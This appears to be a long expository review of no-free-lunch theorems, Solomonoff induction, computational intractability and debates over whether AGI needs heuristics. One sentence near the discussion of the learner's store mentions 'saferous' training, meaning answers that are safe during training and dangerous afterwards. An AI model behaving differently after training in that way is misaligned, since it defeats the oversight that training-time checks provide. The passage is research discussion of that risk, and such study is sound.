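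Past problems cannot supply the assumptions by themselves. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting proof applies to a series of problems. Each function on the 19 numbers can be given its own serial number, from a list of about 2 × 10^24. A series of problems is then itself a function, which assigns a serial number to each problem in turn, so the earlier proof applies unchanged. However many problems the learner has solved, the series that fit its experience are split evenly among all possible functions for the next problem. A learner that has met a thousand straight lines has reason to expect another only if it already assumes that later problems will resemble earlier ones, which is the circle Hume described.

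*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) illustrates this with two professors who design search algorithms. Professor Smith's algorithms have usually beaten Professor Jones's, but there are as many possible universes in which Jones's do better from now on as there are in which Smith's stay ahead.

Natural selection started without knowledge and produced animals that learn. Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test whether it offers a way round the problem. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function on the 19 numbers. Every day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its function sends that number to itself. On the first three days the numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contains every function in equal proportion, the survivors of those three days are exactly the functions that fit the three observations.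 On the fourth day, with a new number, one in 19 of them survives, which is no better than chance.

A small change to the starting population makes a large difference. Suppose that one creature in a thousand starts with f1 and the rest are as before. Only one in 6,859 of the others survives the first three days, so f1 creatures then make up about 87% of the survivors, and about 88% of all those survivors live through the fourth day. The starting share of f1 is still small, but it is far larger than its share of one in 2 × 10^24 in the even population.

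Ebtekar and colleagues think that real evolution had a head start of this kind. Molecules easily arrange themselves into simple computing devices, they argue, which makes easily computed functions common from the beginning. If so, the first inductive bias came from chemistry without anyone having to choose it.

### How much depends on counting all worlds equally

The count gives every possible world equal weight, and nearly all of them have no pattern. Only one in 15 quintillion of the functions on 19 numbers is a cubic or simpler. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) say that learning is possible only if we exclude such artificial cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that a tie between all methods means little if it comes from assuming a universe where learning is impossible.

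Wolpert denies that his theorems imply that we should give all worlds equal weight. He uses equal weighting only to compare methods and to prove results about unequal weightings. Another of his formulas, which holds for any weighting, shows that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the world it is used in. But he also shows that all methods again perform equally well if we average over all possible weightings, and he concludes that anyone who prefers a method has to argue that the actual world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average gives equal weight to all the weightings, so it repeats the disputed assumption at a higher level. They think Wolpert has to justify that assumption.

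The tie also depends on scoring each prediction as either right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) noted that it can fail under other scoring rules, such as squared error. In the 19-number example, always guessing 9 gives an average squared error of 30, while always guessing 0 gives 111, because 9 is in the middle of the range. But always guessing 9 ignores the data, so this advantage doesn't come from learning.

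A weaker result is enough for the question about AGI, and it avoids the dispute about averages because it doesn't use any. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe someone who eats oatmeal every morning and predicts from the previous days whether it will be tasty. For any fixed method of prediction, we can construct a history in which every bowl turns out the opposite of what the method predicts. A different method, which predicts exactly that history, gets every bowl right. So every method fails in some world where another would have succeeded.

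### How much a learner has to assume

None of this implies that a learner needs many assumptions. If the learner in the 19-number example assumes a straight line, two observations determine the whole function and the third is a check on that assumption. If it assumes only a polynomial of degree three or lower, four observations are enough.

The assumptions don't have to be about a particular subject either. A preference for short programs, the basis of Solomonoff induction, applies to every subject. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the opposite approach, drawing on the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Sober agreed that every prediction from experience needs some assumption, but denied that they all need the same one. Scientists usually rely on assumptions about the specific case they are studying, and can give reasons for them.

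The proofs also don't show whether an assumption is justified. In cross-validation, for example, a researcher trains several methods on part of the data, tests them on the rest and keeps the one that does best. In "anti-cross-validation", the researcher keeps the worst. The two perform equally well on average according to Wolpert's theorem, but even Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would choose anti-cross-validation. He observes that nobody disputes the assumption behind cross-validation, although it is very hard to express mathematically.

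Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that most of the puzzle disappears if we stop treating learning methods as rules that receive only data. Many standard methods also need a model, meaning a set of candidate functions that the user supplies. The fair question is then whether the method makes good use of the model. For the simplest method, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the examples, they give a guarantee. Its expected error rate on new cases exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

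√(ln(number of candidates) ÷ (2 × number of examples))

With a thousand examples, this is about 8 percentage points for a million candidates and only about 12 for a trillion. A method that picked the candidate with the most errors would end up close to the worst one, so the first method is better in a clear sense. The guarantee holds for any relation between inputs and outputs, provided the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source.

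Wolpert objects to guarantees of this kind because they take the world as given and average over the samples it might produce. A learner instead has one sample that many worlds might have produced, and Wolpert argues that inferring the world from that sample requires an assumption about which worlds are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that their guarantees do not justify the model itself. Asking for that justification eventually leads back to Hume's problem.

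Their reply works well for a tool whose user understands the task. It helps less with an AGI, which must handle tasks that nobody foresaw and would often have to generate the candidates itself. The procedure for generating them would then be part of the learning method, and the no-free-lunch result would apply to the whole system. The system might also meet new cases from a different source than its examples, which the guarantee would not cover. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that even in today's neural networks, the method is hard to separate from the model.

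### Which heuristics the proofs make unavoidable

If "heuristic" means inductive bias, these proofs establish that heuristics are unavoidable for any system that must make definite predictions about unseen cases, including an AGI. This is nearly true by definition, because data can rule out only the functions that contradict them, and any further choice among functions counts as a bias. The counting also shows that the remaining functions are split evenly among the possible answers for each unseen case, so a learner cannot avoid bias by choosing the answer that most of them give.

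The proofs do not show that heuristics are needed in the other senses of the word. Computing time plays no part in them, and a learner with an infinitely fast computer would face the same 288 quintillion functions, so the proofs give no reason to think that anyone needs approximation shortcuts. They do not require piecemeal rules either, since one general assumption, such as that the function is a straight line, already counts as a bias. They cover every mapping from data to predictions, however engineers arrive at it, so they have no bearing on whether training needs tricks.

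## Whether a universal preference for short programs can replace special assumptions

If every learner needs an inductive bias, the best hope for principled learning is a single bias that works for every subject. The leading candidate is the preference for short programs used in Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. A learner that relied on it would need no special assumptions about light, motion or the meanings of words.

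### Measuring simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in a fixed programming language that can express any computation. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares a two-line Python program that prints zeros forever with a six-line one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever, which is longer because it has to keep count. If these are the shortest programs that print the two strings, the string of endless zeros has the lower Kolmogorov complexity.

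Few strings are simple in this sense. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length have a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs. The no-free-lunch theorems are based on weighting every string equally, whereas a preference for short programs gives these rare strings most of the weight.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. The obvious method is to run all programs, from shortest to longest, until one prints the string. But some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can identify them. A search with a time limit may find a short program but cannot always show that it is the shortest.

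### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction keeps every program whose output fits the data, not just the shortest. It gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight, and it predicts the next symbol from the combined weight of the programs it keeps. This combined weight is the probability that a program written by tossing a coin for each bit would produce output beginning with the data seen so far.

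The method has a guarantee stated in terms of log loss. If a predictor gave probability p to the symbol that appeared, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for a probability of 50%, two bits for 25%, and zero for 100%. Since probabilities multiply along a sequence, the total loss on a sequence x is log₂(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

A mixture M gives each predictor a starting weight w and adds up the weighted probabilities:

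M(x) = w₁ × P₁(x) + w₂ × P₂(x) + …

No term is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any single term, w × P(x). Taking logarithms gives

loss of M ≤ loss of any predictor in the mixture + log₂(1 ÷ that predictor's weight)

A predictor with a 100-bit program has a weight of 2^(−100) in the mixture, so the mixture's total loss is at most about 100 bits greater than that predictor's, however long the sequence. Over a million predictions, the extra loss averages at most about 0.0001 bits per prediction. This bound holds for every sequence, even one chosen by an opponent.

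A mixture of two predictors shows how this works. The first always gives the next symbol a 100% chance of being 1, and it starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the weight a ten-bit program would get. The second always gives a 50% chance and starts with the remaining weight. The actual sequence is all ones.

| Ones seen | Weight of "always 1" | Probability given to another 1 | Total loss of the mixture, in bits |
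|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 3% | 52% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 50% | 75% | 9.0 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.95% | just under 10 |

The predictor that was right from the start loses nothing, and the mixture's loss never reaches ten bits.

The guarantee is much weaker when data are scarce. Someone who always guesses 50% loses 100 bits on the first 100 symbols, so up to that point a guarantee with an allowance of 100 bits doesn't ensure better predictions than guessing. A child who learns "horse" from three examples has far less data than that.

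### The choice of computer

The length of a program depends on the language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the standard answer, the invariance theorem. Switching from one universal computer to another changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, because each can run a translator for the other's programs. When a computable rule fully determines a sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so switching computers also changes this limit by at most a constant.

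However, the constant can be large. Neth imagines a "gruesome" computer, after Goodman's "grue", on which ten zeros followed by endless ones has a shorter program than endless zeros. Suppose that on an ordinary computer the program for endless zeros is 20 bits long and the program for the switch to ones is 40. After ten zeros, the learner favours endless zeros over the switch by about a million to one. If the gruesome computer reverses the two lengths, a learner that uses it favours the switch by the same odds after seeing the same data.

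Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a bad choice of prior can do lasting harm to a system that acts. They study AIXI, Hutter's design for an ideal agent, which uses Solomonoff's weighting to predict the results of its actions and chooses those with the highest expected reward. For any routine that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, they construct a prior that gives most of its weight to a world where departing from the routine ends all future reward.

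With one setting of their construction, the agent is 99.9% sure that it lives in such a world. Everything looks normal while it keeps to the routine, so no observation lowers that figure. It will never try anything else as long as it expects the routine to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Yet programs for the ordinary computer need only about ten extra bits on the rigged computer. A system that only made predictions would lose about ten bits and then recover, but the agent may never recover because it never departs from the routine.

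Forcing the agent to explore helps, but Leike and Hutter point out that the known method requires it to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find a natural computer by working out how easily universal computers simulate one another. He looked for a stable set of probabilities over the computers, but none exists. Another idea is to allow only computers that are easy to simulate on some reference computer, but then someone has to choose the reference computer.

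### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam identified a more basic obstacle when he showed that no predictor a computer can run will learn every pattern a computer can produce. Given any such predictor, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by running it at each step and writing down whichever symbol it gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The predictor then never gives the next symbol a probability above 50%. A computer can produce this sequence because it can run the predictor.

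A predictor can estimate the chance of a 1 with an old rule of thumb, (ones seen + 1) ÷ (symbols seen + 2).

| Seen so far | Estimated chance of a 1 | Symbol we write |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The sequence alternates forever. A very short program could predict it perfectly, but this rule does no better than guessing. We could add that short program to the predictor, but the improved predictor would do badly on some other sequence.

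Solomonoff induction escapes Putnam's argument only because no computer can run it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers whether a computable approximation would be enough. A computer can steadily improve its estimate of each weight, but a prediction is a ratio of two weights, and the estimate of a ratio may get worse before it gets better. At some point the user has to stop and predict. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

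There is no reason to expect such contrived sequences in nature, although an opponent with a copy of an AGI's program could produce one. Putnam's argument still matters to whether heuristic construction is unavoidable, because it applies to every computable learner, however fast its hardware. Counting proofs show that a learner needs some inductive bias. Putnam's argument adds that a computable learner needs a narrower assumption than that the data follow some computable pattern.

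### Two defences that conflict

Defenders of Solomonoff induction say the choice of computer does not matter in the long run, because any two versions of the prior will almost certainly converge on the same predictions. They add that although no computer can run the method exactly, computers can approximate it.

Neth argues that defenders cannot rely on both convergence and computable approximation. The versions converge because each gives positive probability to everything the other does. But a computable approximation gives zero probability to the diagonal sequence that Putnam's construction produces for it, while another approximation may give that sequence positive probability. The convergence theorem then no longer applies, and the two approximations might move towards complete disagreement as they receive more of the same data. Allowing only approximations that rule out the same sequences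 would restore agreement, but they would then share an assumption about the world, which the method was supposed to avoid.

One reply is that the learner's real probabilities are the ideal ones, and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Neth doubts that a physical system can have probabilities it cannot compute. This doubt seems right for an AGI, since its behaviour would depend on the probabilities it calculated.

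Sterkenburg also denies that Solomonoff induction justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The same family of priors has other mathematical descriptions that don't mention short programs, and the guarantee comes from giving every predictor some weight. The derivation above supports this second point, because it works for any positive weights. A learner must still give tiny weights to all sufficiently long programs, because there are only finitely many programs of each length and the weights of all programs can add up to at most one. But it can favour any particular long program over all the short ones.

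Sterkenburg also does not accept Solomonoff induction as an ideal for machine learning to aim at. Any computable method counts as an approximation to it on some suitably chosen computer, so telling engineers to approximate it gives them little guidance. Sterkenburg recommends that they study which biases their methods have and where those biases are appropriate.

### Making simplicity relative to what the learner can reach

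Ebtekar and colleagues agree that there is no absolute measure of simplicity. They propose measuring the length of a program relative to all the information the learner can already reach. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with a one-line command, so it is "accessible" to that computer. A program that contains next year's sporting results is not accessible to anyone.

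Storing more text doesn't always help. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a Library of Babel that contains every possible book of 410 pages. Directions to a particular book would be about as complex as the book itself, so the library doesn't make any book easier to obtain.

In the formal version, the computer can read a store, q, which holds everything the learner can look up, including other programming languages. This makes the choice of computer less important, because a short pointer gives access to any language in the store. Ebtekar and colleagues then compare Solomonoff induction on this computer with a rival predictor whose code is p. Their Theorem 3 states that for any data x,

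loss of Solomonoff induction with q − loss of the rival ≤ information in p about x that is not in q + a constant

The information in the rival's code p is the number of bits that Solomonoff induction would save on x if it were given p as well as q. If it loses 1,000 bits with q alone and would lose 940 with both, the rival can be ahead by at most about 60 bits.

The main idea of the proof is that if Solomonoff induction could read the rival's code, it could run that code and would do about as well as the rival or better. The rival's lead can therefore be no larger than the benefit of reading its code.

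This improves on a bound that depends only on the length of the rival's program. A million random digits make a program very long, but they contain no information about the data, so they do not increase the advantage that Theorem 3 allows the rival. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program, even one that uses random numbers, cannot on average create much information about the data beyond what was in the store. Engineers who work only from the store therefore have no reliable way to build a much better predictor.

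### Whether accessibility is still an assumption

Ebtekar and colleagues say that accessibility is an inductive bias, but they change the justification for it. Theorem 3 does not require the world to be simple, or even computable. The learner may predict badly, but no rival within its reach would do much better. Sterkenburg compares this kind of argument to one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who tried to show that induction succeeds whenever success is possible.

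The argument does rely on other assumptions. One is that the engineers who might design a rival are computable processes. If they were not, they might design a predictor that the theorem treats as unattainable. Another is that everyone can agree on a reference computer that keeps the constants small, though Ebtekar and colleagues think the exact choice among such computers matters little.

Theorem 3 also applies only to log loss, which lets a learner hedge by giving probabilities. If the learner must instead guess the next symbol and each guess is scored only as right or wrong, there are sequences on which Solomonoff induction gets every symbol wrong, even though either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time. No computer can produce these sequences, and Ebtekar and colleagues do not think they would arise naturally. But an AGI often has to commit to a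 single action, so it cannot simply rely on the theorem.

Even with the store and the computer fixed, predictions can still depend on where the learner begins the current sequence. Suppose it has seen a long run of zeros. If it treats them as the beginning of the current sequence, it becomes almost certain that the next symbol is 0. If it puts them in the store and starts a new sequence, the probability of a 1 never falls below a certain minimum, however long the run was. Treating everything as one sequence is better for reducing total loss over a lifetime, while starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new task.

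The store can also have biases. If all a learner's records and languages described emeralds as grue, "all emeralds are grue" would be more accessible to it than "all emeralds are green". Ebtekar and colleagues give an example from AI safety, in which a system trained on safe answers has also been trained on "saferous" ones, which are safe while some condition of training holds and dangerous afterwards. They hope their theory will help with such cases but do not claim to have solved them.

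Solomonoff induction therefore replaces many special assumptions with a general one, plus whatever the learner already has in its store. For an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, the general assumption is a heuristic only in the sense that it is an inductive bias. Such a learner needs no approximation shortcuts, piecemeal rules or training tricks. No machine can be that learner, though, and Sterkenburg's objection that any approximation loses the universal guarantee that made the ideal attractive still applies.

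### Signs of the same preference in neural networks

Real networks might still have a similar bias without anyone having designed it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into a yes or a no. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. Simple functions appeared exponentially more often than complex ones.

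They then weakened this bias by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the combinations until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner with no bias, which chose at random among the roughly 2 × 10^19 functions that fit the training examples, did no better than chance.

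Even in the network with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This was not enough because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. To keep the complex functions from outweighing the simple ones, a bias has to halve a function's probability with each extra bit, as Solomonoff's weighting does. The normal network came close to this. The experiment is good evidence that the bias causes the generalisation, because the researchers varied the bias, although a wider range of starting parameters could also affect training in other ways.

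Sterkenburg accepts that the result is interesting but objects to treating this bias as a stand-in for "the" universal one. The researchers measured simplicity with a particular compression method, and other methods would favour other functions. They report similar results with several measures, which helps, but a few measures are far from covering all possible computers.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) tests language models for a preference for short programs, using number sequences generated from short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and this preference for simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model.

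GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from human writing, so the researchers also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters. It also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than would be expected by chance. Trained versions had an even stronger preference, so part of it comes from the network's design and part from its training data.

In another experiment, they arranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, as images with one pixel for each column. Networks designed for photographs learned to classify the data and generalised well, although neighbouring pixels had no special connection. A bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy. This suggests that a network's bias can be useful well outside the subject it was designed for.

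Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real data from many fields share a simple structure, and that the no-free-lunch theorems should not influence how models are built. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that simplicity is always relative to something. They add that justifying a bias toward simplicity by its past success is circular in the way Hume described.

The networks' preference also differs from Solomonoff's. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer, the design behind most language models, does limited computation for each input, so it cannot run many short programs that take a long time to finish. Ebtekar and colleagues think that models that write out intermediate steps come closer to universal computation.

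It is less clear why networks have this bias. Ebtekar and colleagues describe two possible explanations. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in wide networks of a basic type, functions that a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large share of the parameter settings, so a random search is more likely to find one of them. Arthur Jacot (2026) linked a measure of the size of a network's parameters to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. His result depends on certain assumptions, and nobody knows whether ordinary training keeps this measure small.

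Other researchers have trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction directly. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs with a time limit and trained a network to predict the output, using no real data. They wanted the network to learn to find the pattern in a new sequence while reading it. Aditya Cowsik and colleagues (2026) extended the method by letting the generator of random programs evolve alongside the network.

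Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to these projects too. If a network generalises well to new sequences, that must be partly because the network and its training method had a suitable bias before training, and not only because the network learned a universal bias from its data.

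## Proofs about limited computing time, and designs that approximate ideal inference

Even a learner with a perfect prior has to calculate with it, and no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, so a real machine has to approximate it. To come close to what opponents of the heuristic view call a principled method, the approximation needs a proven limit on its error, not just a tendency to work.

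### The cost of trying every program

Suppose a computer could run a billion programs a second and check each against the data. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so each extra bit of program length doubles the work.

| Program length | Number of programs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | about 36 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years |
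| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^13 years |

The last figure is about 3,000 times the age of the universe, and 100 bits is about a dozen characters of text. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a million times faster would need about as long for the 80-bit programs as the first computer needs for the 60-bit programs.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because many programs run for longer than a billionth of a second and some never stop. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method that copes with programs that never stop. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the computer's time that halves with every extra bit of program length. It tests each answer a program produces and stops at the first one that passes. If some program of n bits solves the problem in t steps, the search needs at most about 2^n × t steps, plus the time for testing.

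On a machine that takes a billion steps a second, Levin search would need at most about one second to match a 20-bit program that solves a problem in 1,000 steps. For a 60-bit program that takes as many steps, the limit is more than 36,000 years. Computer scientists call the method optimal because the factor 2^n, where n is the program's length in bits, doesn't grow with the size of the problem. The method also works only where answers are quick to test. For example, division quickly checks a proposed factor of a large number, but there is no way to check a theory against observations that haven't happened yet.

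Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, AIXItl, has the same weakness. It considers programs up to a chosen length and running time, and the computation needed for each decision doubles with every bit added to the length limit. Potapov and colleagues consider two AIXItl agents playing rock-paper-scissors, one with more computing power than the other. They expect the stronger agent to win consistently. A player short of computing time can therefore do better by choosing moves at random, which would draw on average, than by imitating AIXI.

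### "The unavoidable heuristic"

Perception is the clearest example of why Potapov and colleagues want to add a cognitive bias to universal induction. A direct search for a program that describes an image of a million bits or more would involve far more than 10^100,000 alternatives. Natural perception avoids this search because it is strongly biased towards regularities that are common in the real world. They think it can still learn stimuli with almost any regularity, and they want a machine to have both this bias and this generality.

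Potapov and colleagues split the work by having the learner model each part of its experience separately, but fully separate descriptions would repeat whatever the parts have in common. Suppose that each of 1,000 photographs takes 10,000 bits to describe, and that 4,000 of those bits concern things common to all the photographs, such as how edges and surfaces behave. Separate descriptions take 10 million bits, while stating the common part once reduces the total to about 6 million. Potapov and colleagues call the common part a representation, and the learner uses it as prior information for each new image.

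They call this splitting "almost" unavoidable, but they call reducing the sum over all programs to a finite and typically small number of models "the unavoidable heuristic". Reducing the sum is an approximation shortcut. The choice of representation is closer to an inductive bias because it makes some regularities easier to find than others.

Approximation is indeed unavoidable for the sum over all programs, but some infinite sums have short, exact answers. One example is the old rule of thumb that failed on Putnam's diagonal sequence, (ones seen + 1) ÷ (symbols seen + 2). It gives the exact average over every possible coin, from one that never lands heads to one that always does, if all are equally likely beforehand.

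In 1995, Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published a more powerful example called context tree weighting, which averages over predictors that look back at a limited number of recent symbols. For binary data with a limit of six symbols, there are about 210 billion such predictors, which differ in how far they look back in each situation. The method averages over all of them exactly, yet it updates only seven records for each new symbol because the predictors share most of their parts. It cannot represent patterns that depend on symbols beyond the limit.

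If a learner discards all but 1,000 models and weights those equally, the earlier bound on mixtures still holds, and its total log loss is at most 10 bits more than that of the best model it kept. The bound doesn't cover the models it discarded. Suppose it discards a model with a starting weight of one in a billion, and that model would have predicted every symbol correctly while the others gave each symbol a probability of 50%. After 30 symbols the discarded model's weight would have roughly equalled the combined weight of the others, and after 40 it would have been about 1,100 times as large. The learner could see that its predictions were poor, but not that the discarded model would have done better.

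### Inference when the model is already known

Calculating probabilities can be hard even when the learner has the right model. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus a table for each variable giving its probabilities for every state of its causes. Doctors might use one to work back from symptoms to diseases. The simplest way to calculate a probability is to go through every combination of values and add up the probabilities of those that match, but 100 yes-or-no variables have 2^100 combinations, as many as there are 100-bit programs.

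Inference is faster in networks where each variable has at most one direct cause. The computer can combine the probabilities one arrow at a time, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of variables. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks in general is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none. According to *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, solving such a problem takes astronomical resources for all but trivially small inputs.

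The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the network. The puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "A is true or B is false". A coin toss sets each variable, and a final variable is true if every condition holds and false otherwise. The probability that this final variable is true is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could always calculate that probability quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and solving these puzzles is a standard example of an NP-hard problem.

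Approximation can sometimes avoid the difficulty of exact inference. A computer can simulate the network 10,000 times and count how often an event occurs. The resulting estimate is provably within 1.4 percentage points of the true probability at least 95% of the time, however many variables the network has.

Approximation becomes harder when the learner has to take observations into account. To find the probability of a disease given five symptoms, the simplest method simulates patients and throws away those without all five. If only one patient in a million has all five, 10,000 usable cases take about 10 billion simulations. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that getting such a probability to within any fixed margin smaller than 50 percentage points is also NP-hard. A method that always answers "50%" is never off by more than 50 points, and no fast method can guarantee appreciably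 better than that on every network. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij made the same point in the title of a 2011 article, *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*.

These worst-case results mean that any fast method fails on some networks, but they don't show how often such networks occur. In 1997 Dagum and Luby themselves gave a fast approximation for networks in which no probability in the tables is very close to zero. *10 quick takes about AGI* is right that a hard worst case does not make a typical case hard. But it goes too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. It bases this on the claim that the theory's results mainly concern deterministic methods that must solve every case, whereas the 1993 result also covers randomised methods.

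An AGI's designers could therefore restrict the system to models on which exact inference is fast, which gives it a stronger inductive bias, or allow richer models and rely on shortcuts that lack a general guarantee. The hardness results do not require either option in particular, but they make it very unlikely that a system could avoid both.

### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

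van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that no feasible method could learn human-like behaviour from data at all. Their argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, and grants the engineer several advantages:

1. Human behaviour comes from a computation, so there is some program that would reproduce it.
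2. Ingenia can collect perfect examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it.
3. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, to find a program that fits in the available memory.
4. The method need not always work. It only needs a non-negligible chance of finding a program that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

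If a situation takes n bits to describe, an advantage over chance is "non-negligible" when it is at least 1/n^d for some fixed number d, once n is large enough. With d = 2 and n = 100, an advantage of one in ten thousand would be enough. The method must also be fast, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The proof uses a result that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022. It concerns a set of examples that each pair a string of bits with a 0 or a 1. Either a small, fast program can predict the 0 or 1 perfectly from the string, or no small program can predict it noticeably better than chance. Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is intractable, even when one of them is guaranteed to hold.

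Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it Hirahara's examples and test the program it found on fresh ones. If the program did better than chance, a perfect predictor would exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none. This test would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible if the problem is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method cannot exist. They call existing AI systems "decoys" and add that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because putting the pieces together would be just as hard.

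If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would not support the heuristic view of AGI. It covers any method and requires only performance slightly better than chance, so it would rule out learning by heuristics as well as by any other method.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof does not apply to Ingenia's task. The task is described as learning from examples of human behaviour, but the proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's examples, so solving Ingenia's problem would not necessarily solve Hirahara's.

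Human behaviour is highly structured. The rules of chess, for instance, exclude most of the moves a program might consider. Guerzhoy shows the problem with ignoring such structure by replacing "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition on ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that this task is intractable too, yet neural networks succeeded at it in 2012. The proof would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

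The appendix to the 2024 article requires the method to work whatever the source of the examples. Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can be valid on that reading, but it then shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The requirement also undermines the idea that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one, because having to learn from any source makes the task harder, even though perfect data make it easier.

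One way to try to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as Hirahara's examples. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input beyond recovery. But people usually need pen and paper to follow such algorithms, and learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps. Guerzhoy also thinks that any repair would have to deal with inductive bias, since a method suited to human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible.

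The objection seems decisive against the proof, even though an AGI has to cope with situations that nobody foresaw. People would also fail a test on arbitrary sources, since nobody can learn to predict the output of a good cipher by looking at it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves a simple related point about averages. If a system scores 90%, 80% and 10% on three tasks, its average can be anything from 10% to 90%, depending on how often each task comes up. A claim that a system is or isn't an AGI therefore has to specify the mix of tasks, or at least restrict it.

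In Radboud University's 2026 announcement *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij repeats that no amount of training can bring AI systems to human-level cognition, but does not address Guerzhoy's objection. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts such arguments by the limitation they appeal to and finds that even those that can be formalized fall far short of proof. The usual reasons are that cognitive science is not developed enough or that worst-case results leave the average case open. Language models predict human writing far better than chance. This does not prove that they will reach every human ability, but it is hard to reconcile with a theorem that is supposed to apply to even the slightest success.

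### How limited time changes what there is to learn

Computing limits may also change which model a learner ought to have. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a time limit:

length of the program + expected log loss of its predictions

The data's epiplexity is the length of the best program, and it measures the structure the learner can use. The remaining loss is the part that looks random to the learner.

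Suppose a 10-bit program treats 1,000 bits of data as coin tosses, so its length and loss total 1,010 bits. A slower 200-bit program finds a pattern that reduces the loss to 600 bits, for a total of 800. A learner with enough time should use the slower program, and for that learner the data contain 200 bits of structure. A learner without enough time has to use the 10-bit program, and for that learner the same data contain only 10 bits of structure.

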